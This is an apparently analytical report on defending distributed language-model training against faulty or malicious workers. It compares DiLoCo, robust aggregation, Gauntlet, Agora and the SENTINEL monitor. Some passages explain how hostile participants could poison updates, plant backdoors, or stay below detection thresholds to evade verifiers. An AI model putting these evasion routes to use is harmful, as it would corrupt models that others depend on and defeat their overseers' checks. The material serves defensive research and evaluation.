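Suppose w is 10 and two workers end their local steps at 9.4 and 9.0. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.6 and 1.0, which average to 0.8. If the outer optimizer is plain SGD with learning rate 1, the new w is 9.2, the average of the two models. Keiblinger and colleagues note that with H = 1, this outer optimizer makes DiLoCo roughly equivalent to ordinary distributed training.

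A pseudo-gradient is as large as a gradient, but workers exchange it only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of about H. With H = 30 on the 25 Gbit/s links from the earlier example, workers compute for 13 minutes between exchanges of 8.5 minutes, so they spend 60% of their time computing instead of 5%. A 1 Gbit/s link is still too slow for this model, because workers would compute only 38% of the time even with H = 300.

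The lower frequency also makes robust rules more affordable. Multi-Krum's extra 50% of traffic, for example, arises only once per round.

Charles and colleagues tested how DiLoCo's results change with model size. They tuned it for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the fitted trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with H = 30. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary distributed training, so negative values are better:

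| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Using several workers with DiLoCo raises the loss less as models grow. DiLoCo can improve training even with one worker, where it saves no communication, because the outer momentum itself helps. Longer intervals between synchronizations raised the loss only slowly, and less for larger models. In simulations for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, the bandwidth needed for workers to spend half their time computing fell from 127 Gbit/s to 19 when they synchronized every 10 steps (H = 10) and to 2 with H = 100.

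These results cover only a few workers, and the loss increases as more are added. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) adds that most studies compare only how well models predict text, and that few examine how well the models perform practical tasks after fine-tuning.

DiLoCo can also use sparsification. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes a version in which each worker sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient and can carry the rest over to the next round (error feedback). SparseLoCo, used in the 72-billion-parameter run Covenant-72B, works similarly. Sparsification brings back the problem of unequal masks for robust rules, because honest workers may select different entries.

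### Why pseudo-gradients fit the theory poorly

The (α, f) criterion assumes that honest vectors equal the true gradient on average, which pseudo-gradients generally do not, even without noise. For the loss 5w₁² + ½w₂², the gradient at the point (1, 1) is (10, 1). Thirty gradient steps with learning rate 0.1 lead from there to about (0, 0.04), so the pseudo-gradient is (1, 0.96), which points 38° away from the gradient but leads almost straight to the minimum. A guarantee that an update is close in angle to the gradient is therefore little evidence of whether the update is good. Charles and colleagues note that the averaged pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function.

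The definition of (f, κ)-robustness applies to any vectors, so a robust rule still returns a vector close to the honest workers' mean pseudo-gradient if their pseudo-gradients are similar. A convergence proof must separately show that this mean improves the model.

How closely honest workers agree depends on H. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a simplified analysis with SGD as both optimizers limits the average squared distance between workers after H steps to

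2γ²s²H,

where γ is the local learning rate and s² bounds the gradient variance. Workers can therefore drift apart even when they draw on the same data, and attackers can hide within the drift.

More local steps can still help. If the gradient stays roughly constant, H steps move the parameters by about γH‖g‖, while the noise grows only in proportion to √H. With 30 steps, the noise is 5.5 times smaller relative to the progress, as if the batch were 30 times larger. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that the error remaining after training might fall with more local steps, because each update is roughly an average of several gradients.

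This advantage disappears when honest workers drift apart because their data differ. They then move steadily towards different solutions, so the distance between them can grow in proportion to H, as fast as their progress does. The advantage also weakens when local training has nearly converged, because further steps then add little progress.

*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the interval between synchronisations during training by measuring the drift and how well the pseudo-gradients agree. Its measure of agreement equals the number of workers if all pseudo-gradients are identical, and 1 if they have equal lengths and are perpendicular to one another. It synchronised 27% less often than DiLoCo without a higher average training loss. But it takes these measurements from all workers, so a Byzantine worker could force more frequent exchanges by reporting an enormous pseudo-gradient.

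Fewer rounds also give each accepted false update more weight. With H = 30, a run of 30,000 steps has 1,000 rounds, and each accepted pseudo-gradient represents 30 steps of training. The outer momentum carries a false update into later rounds. With the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, the update's total effect is ten times its effect under plain SGD, although the effect of honest updates grows by the same factor.

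Defences that rely on history also take longer to respond. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 averages over about 100 rounds, which is 3,000 local steps here. DiLoCo normally applies its outer momentum after averaging, which is too late to help a robust rule. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff* describes a variant that would suit one better, in which each worker adds momentum to its own pseudo-gradient before the workers average the results.

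### Theory and tests of robust rules with local steps

Most theory of Byzantine resilience assumes one gradient per exchange. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) cites only four earlier studies that deal with local steps or workers that skip rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* covers both and gives a condition on how many workers the server must sample each round. Gupta and colleagues leave local steps to future work.

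Molodtsov and colleagues test each worker's update on a small set of trial data kept by the server, instead of comparing workers with one another. The server measures how much each update would lower the loss on that data, gives more weight to updates that lower it more, and ignores those that raise it. This test suits pseudo-gradients because an update has to improve the model, not resemble a gradient. The method also needs only one honest worker instead of a majority.

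The guarantee depends on how well the trial data represent the honest workers' data, and an error remains when those data differ. A backdoor that does not hurt performance on ordinary examples could also pass the test. The theory also covers local steps and optimizers such as Adam, but the main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a similar network on heart recordings.

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) replaced the average of the pseudo-gradients for language models with rules designed for combining separately fine-tuned models. Their best method, IsoLoCo, sums the workers' changes to each layer's weight matrix and makes all the singular values of the sum equal. It outperformed DiLoCo in tests with up to 128 workers and on models of up to about a billion parameters.

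These rules are not Byzantine-resilient, and the experiments had no attackers. IsoLoCo starts from a sum, so one Byzantine worker can choose that sum and control the result. TIES, another rule in the comparison, averages only the values in each coordinate whose sign matches a weighted majority. Unlike the vote in signSGD, this vote gives larger values more weight, so one huge value can decide the sign.

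No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested Krum, a median or a similar robust rule under attack on pseudo-gradients from a large language model. DiLoCo's results with honest workers and the robust rules' results on small image classifiers do not show how DiLoCo would work with these rules.

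## How large training runs guard against bad workers

Robust aggregation rules tolerate bad workers without identifying them, but large training runs mostly try to find the bad worker, discard its work and average the rest. How well this works depends on whether the fault is an accident in a company's own cluster or deliberate sabotage by a stranger.

### Silent errors in a data centre

A processor crash is easy to notice, but silent hardware errors, also called silent data corruption, can go undetected. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two developers. Meta attributed six interruptions to such errors during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 accelerators, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six were among 419 unexpected interruptions in those 54 days, a total cited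 in *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). The counts of silent errors include only those that someone noticed.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that makes healthy machines produce bit-identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. To measure the gradient error in a single step, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step.

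Some individual numbers were wrong by a factor of trillions, but the gradient as a whole barely changed. The largest error in any step was 5.1% of the gradient's length, and on 14 of the 15 machines the error stayed below 4%. If one of 100 workers makes a 5% error, averaging reduces it to about 0.05%. Krum would help little here, because it can't distinguish a gradient with a 5% error from the others when ordinary mini-batch noise is larger than that.

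Small errors can still do harm. In pre-training tests, the loss on the faulty machines stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the parameters drifted apart. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one faulty machine, however, the loss spiked near the end, and the model scored 0% on a reading test. Each faulty machine trained its model alone in these experiments, so no healthy machines diluted its errors. But real runs last much longer, which gives errors more time to cause a spike.

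### Tests, alarms and repeated steps

Cloud providers try to screen out bad machines. The provider that Ma and colleagues worked with stress-tests every new machine, then has it train a small language model and compares the results with precomputed correct values. It tests the machine again when a customer returns it. But a training run can occupy a machine for months between tests, and some of the 15 machines had passed at first and failed only after use in training.

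Operators can watch for sudden changes during a run. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that faults can cause short spikes in the loss, the gradient's length and the attention logits, the scores that determine how strongly a model relates one word to another. Their detector uses such signs to flag potentially harmful updates, and the system then recomputes the most recent step. This effectively limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Recomputing a step on the same machine helps only if the error does not recur, so operators must still remove a permanently defective chip.

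Alarms inside the model's calculations can catch some errors before they reach the parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests two such alarms by injecting faults into language models with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. One of the alarms recomputes part of the attention calculation. When a fault changed 100,000 numbers, the alarms caught it 86% of the time in the larger model and 78% in the smaller. When a fault changed only ten numbers, the rates were 43% and 41%. The alarms produced one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, so repeating steps after false alarms would take very little time.

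Repeating the work on another machine is more reliable than using checksums. Ma and colleagues found that checksums on matrix multiplications missed errors and raised false alarms. They suggest adding a shadow worker that receives the same data as one of the regular workers in each step, so that the system can compare their gradients. Google used a similar method for Gemini, with scanners on standby machines.

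With 100 workers, a shadow adds 1% to the computation. If it checks the workers in turn, it takes at most 100 steps to catch a machine that errs at every step, but about 10,000 steps on average to catch one that errs in 1% of its steps. This delay matters because silent errors are intermittent. One of the 15 machines made none in the first 450 steps of pre-training.

### Why cluster owners average

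Operators of large clusters do not seem to have published a reason for choosing averaging over robust rules. According to Avraham and colleagues, operators handle failures by saving checkpoints often, keeping spare machines, and using software that detects a failure and restarts the run. This works because the owner can replace a faulty accelerator with an identical one and continue from the last checkpoint.

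The measurements by Ma and colleagues suggest another reason. Most silent errors are too small for a robust rule to detect, and a large one tends to show up as a spike, after which the operator can go back a step. Ordinary training also clips the averaged gradient, which limits the size of a step even if an enormous false value ruins its direction. A robust rule would help with errors that are large enough to matter but do not trigger an alarm. However, it would add overhead at every step, and no published measurement shows how common such errors are.

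An open project cannot inspect or replace its volunteers' machines. Some training runs over the internet avoid this problem by choosing their participants. Only approved contributors could join the run that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 machines.

### Paying for updates that lower the loss

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, let anyone join. Participants trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds and earned cryptocurrency tokens through the Bittensor blockchain. A system called Gauntlet decided whose updates to use and how much to pay for them. Its main test asks whether an update Δ improves the model on a random sample of training data. If L(θ) is the loss with the current parameters θ, the update's score is

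L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ),

where β is a small step size. An update that lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.98 scores 0.02. A round works as follows:

1. Each participant computes a compressed update, partly from data assigned only to it, and uploads it within a fixed time window.
2. A validator, a computer that scores the participants, checks many of them for punctuality and correct format. It also compares a few of their parameters with its own, to see whether they are training the current model.
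3. It picks five participants at random and calculates their loss scores.
4. It ranks the five and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as the results of games change chess ratings.
5. It checks whether each of the five updates helps more on the participant's assigned data than on random data.
6. It combines the updates of the 15 participants with the best overall scores, giving each the same weight.

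The validator uses ranks because the loss scores fluctuate from round to round. The fifth step discourages copying. A copied update helps about equally on both sets of data, so the copier passes about half the time. The validator counts each pass as +1 and each failure as −1, then multiplies the running average by the participant's rating to get the overall score. A copier's average stays near zero, so its overall score does too. Payment grows with the square of the score, which is meant to make running ten GPUs as one strong participant pay more than running them as ten weak ones.

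Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single bad update can do damage before its sender's score falls. They considered robust aggregation, but say that many of the more sophisticated methods add significant overhead or slow convergence. Instead, they scale every update to the same length, then use only the sign of each entry in the combined update.

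One participant then has a fifteenth of the total weight but can have more influence than that. If the other 14 updates were perpendicular to one another, their sum would be only 3.7 times as long as one update, so an attacker's update would be more than a quarter as long as the honest sum. The final sign step also gives every entry equal size, so a small change that flips an entry's sign reverses the full-sized update to that parameter.

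The finished model roughly matched one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, although the participants may have used more data than the conventional run. In separate simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to an honest participant that processed twice as much data and a lower rating to an honest participant whose model was three steps behind. The researchers say that scaling the updates greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine participants in practice, but they give no measurements.

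### Covenant-72B

A year later, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed during the run. The system combined an average of 16.9 updates per round, with a maximum of 20. Each participant needed at least eight data-centre GPUs because it had to hold the whole model.

As in DiLoCo, participants took 30 local steps between exchanges and sent pseudo-gradients, which the SparseLoCo optimizer compressed. SparseLoCo divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, by absolute value. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position. A chunk therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of 146 less than the 131,072 needed at full precision. This shrinks an update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Each participant carries over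 the values it left out to later rounds.

The report gives 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, which keeps the GPUs busy 94.5% of the time. But the bandwidth limits it lists, 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, are too low for this. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes over two minutes, and downloading 19 other updates takes about ten. If the limits were in megabytes per second instead, they would be eight times higher and would roughly account for the 70 seconds.

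Each participant in Covenant-72B sent only one in every 64 numbers of its update, so a coordinate-wise median would have been zero almost everywhere unless participants chose largely the same entries. Covenant-72B instead averaged the selected updates, after scaling them relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate with an unusually large one.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, about seven more than the system used. Some of the rejected updates had failed a check or scored poorly, but Lidin and colleagues do not say how many were hostile. The final model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Open participation can therefore produce a useful model at this scale. Lidin and colleagues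 describe no experiment with attackers, so their report does not show how much hostile participation the run could have withstood.

### When each worker holds only part of the model

Avraham and colleagues built Agora, a system that lets people take part in training with a single consumer GPU. It divides the model into stages of one or more consecutive layers and gives each worker one stage. The company Pluralis used 330 contributed machines and some of its own to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

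The model had seven stages, and several workers held copies of each. Coordinating machines, called trainers, sent every batch through one worker per stage. Each worker received activations (the numbers computed by the previous stage), applied its own layers to them and returned the result. After the last stage computed the loss, gradients with respect to the activations passed back through the same workers, and each worker used them to compute gradients for its own parameters. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage averaged 5% of their parameters to keep their copies similar.

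In this arrangement, no worker computes a full gradient by itself, although the (α, f) criterion and most robust rules assume that each one does. A false activation also corrupts the work of honest workers. Suppose the first of two workers multiplies its input by a = 2 and the second multiplies the result by b = 3. For the input 1, the first worker should send 2 and the second should output 6. If the target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for b is (6 − 5) × 2 = 2. If the first worker sends −2 instead, the second worker outputs −6 and computes a gradient of (−6 − 5) × (−2) = 22. This is eleven times too large, even though the second worker did its own computation correctly.

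An honest majority of workers therefore does not guarantee that most gradients are uncorrupted. If a quarter of the workers in each of 16 stages are malicious and batches take random routes, only 1% of the batches avoid all of them. A robust rule that compares workers within one stage would then receive mostly corrupted gradients, many of them from honest workers. Half of the batches would avoid every malicious worker only if no more than about 4% of the workers in each stage were malicious.

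Agora relies heavily on machines that Pluralis controls. The company ran the first and last stages alone and kept four of its own workers in every other stage. Its machines also computed all the parameter averages, so contributors could not falsify an average directly, but they could still send false parameters to be averaged. A service called the Authorizer can check that a new machine is fast enough, is reachable and runs an unmodified copy of the software. It issues credentials that expire, so the operator can exclude a bad participant by not renewing their credentials. The software check makes cheating harder, but the contributor still has physical control of the machine.

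Avraham and colleagues tested their averaging procedure by switching off up to five workers mid-round. More than 90% of the data still got through, and later rounds were unaffected. This shows that the system tolerates crashed workers, which are much easier to deal with than ones that return plausible but false numbers.

### Watching the signals between stages

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against false activations and activation gradients. All traffic between stages passes through trusted machines called verifiers. A verifier averages the signals from each stage's workers, keeps a running average of the results in the same way as worker momentum, and measures how far each new signal is from that running average. It does not repeat the workers' calculations.

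The verifier uses four measures of distance, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. For each measure, it records the distances it classifies as normal and flags a worker whose distance is too far from their median. The allowed gap from the median depends on the spread of the middle half of the recorded distances. If that half runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and the median is 1.0, the initial rule flags any distance below 0.7 or above 1.3. The verifier then adjusts the allowed gap to keep false alarms rare.

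A worker is removed from the run after five violations, or immediately if a distance is more than a hundred times its limit. A long period of good behaviour cancels a violation. When a verifier flags a worker, it also alerts the verifiers further along the route, so that they don't flag honest workers for errors that came from the flagged one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 600 million parameters for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. A quarter of the workers in the attacked stages were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at the same time. The table shows a selection of the results, where a lower loss is better:

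| Attack | Attackers detected | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with subtle noise | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Activation gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Activation gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Signs flipped in 1% of activation gradient entries | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

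SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it missed did little harm, and they prove that undetected errors can keep training away from a stationary point by at most an amount proportional to the detection threshold. However, the last attack in the table raised the loss by about 4.5%, which an operator would hardly ignore. That is more than the 3.9% by which DiLoCo raised the smallest model's loss in the earlier comparison. Flipping signs at random is also a crude attack, and one designed to stay below the threshold might do more damage.

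The researchers tested attackers who knew how SENTINEL works. These attackers kept their own running averages and pushed the signals gradually towards a chosen target, and SENTINEL detected all of them. In other tests, it performed less well. False alarms rose sharply once more than 60% of the malicious workers coordinated their attacks. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught every worker that sent old activations, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were malicious. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it detected 69% of the attackers in a mixed attack, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

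The method also needs honest workers during a warm-up of about 1,000 steps and in the first and last stages, and an honest majority in every other stage. The last condition is hard to guarantee when each stage has few workers. If a quarter of all volunteers are malicious and the organiser assigns eight at random to each of 16 stages, the chance that at least one stage lacks an honest majority is about 85%. The experiments avoided this by spreading the malicious workers evenly.

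SENTINEL leaves the averaging within each stage unprotected, so Dolatabadi and colleagues also combined it with Krum and Bulyan. Under mixed attacks on the signals between stages, the loss was 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, compared to 3.83 with averaging. No one attacked the averaging itself, so the test shows how much the rules raised the loss but not how well they protect against such attacks. Three of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, and to tolerate that many, Krum's original guarantee requires at least nine workers and Bulyan's at least 15.

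### Checking work compared with robust aggregation

SENTINEL looks for unusual signals. An organiser can also recompute some of the work and compare the results, as the validators of Gorbunov and colleagues do. Recomputation requires shared data and exactly reproducible calculations. If the organiser checks a random 1% of contributions, a worker that cheats every time is caught after about 100 rounds on average, while one that cheats only ten times has a 90% chance of escaping detection. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks for split models because some attacks can damage training within a few steps.

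In refereed delegation, the organiser gives the same job to at least two workers and investigates only when their results differ. Arun and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in *Verde* (2025). A referee compares the two workers' records halfway through the job. If the records differ there, the first disputed step is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. The referee then searches that half the same way, and can find the first disputed step among a million in about 20 comparisons. It recomputes only that step to decide who is right.

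One honest worker per job is enough, so protection against f colluders takes f + 1 copies of the work instead of the 2f + 1 needed for a majority vote. But even two copies halve the useful computing capacity. If colluders receive all the copies of a job, they can agree on a false result without triggering a dispute. Lidin and colleagues (2025) add that this kind of verification only confirms that a worker carried out a prescribed computation. It doesn't allow participants to improve their updates by using extra data, a practice that Gauntlet rewards.

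The methods rest on different assumptions and leave different openings for an attacker with patience:

| Method | Main assumptions | Added cost | What a patient attacker could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | An honest majority with similar gradients | Access to individual gradients and, for some rules, distances between them | A small bias in every round |
| Loss tests | A trusted validator and representative test data | Loss calculations for a sample of updates | Changes that the test data do not reveal |
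| Recomputing samples | Shared data and reproducible calculations | In proportion to the share of work checked | A few false updates before detection |
| Refereed disputes | One honest worker per job and reproducible calculations | At least twice the computation | Control of jobs that only colluders receive |
| Monitoring between stages | Trusted verifiers and an honest majority in each stage | Routing all signals through verifiers | Lasting errors below the threshold |

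Loss tests take about a third as much computation per token as training because the validator only runs the model forwards. Like the trial-data test of Molodtsov and colleagues, they suit pseudo-gradients but can miss a backdoor. A participant could earn a good rating through honest work and then use that rating to plant a backdoor. Baruch and colleagues showed that robust aggregation can also fail to stop backdoors.

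Combining methods can close some of these gaps. Scaling updates to equal length limits the damage from a single false update, which gives occasional checks more time to find the sender. Gorbunov and colleagues tested one such combination, clipping with random recomputation, under attack, but their largest model had about 18 million parameters.

### Tested attacks and unreported ones

SENTINEL has the strongest evidence of resistance to bad workers among the systems for large language models described here, because the researchers tested it against known attacks and compared the results with unprotected training. The tests covered models of up to 4 billion parameters, runs of 5,000 steps and attacks that the researchers chose themselves.

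In the Gauntlet runs, strangers took part with real money at stake, and the finished models scored well on benchmarks despite any hostile updates. But nobody knows how many hostile updates there were. Participants who want tokens have good reason to send useful work or low-effort imitations of it, and little reason to sabotage the model. Good benchmark scores also cannot rule out a successful backdoor.
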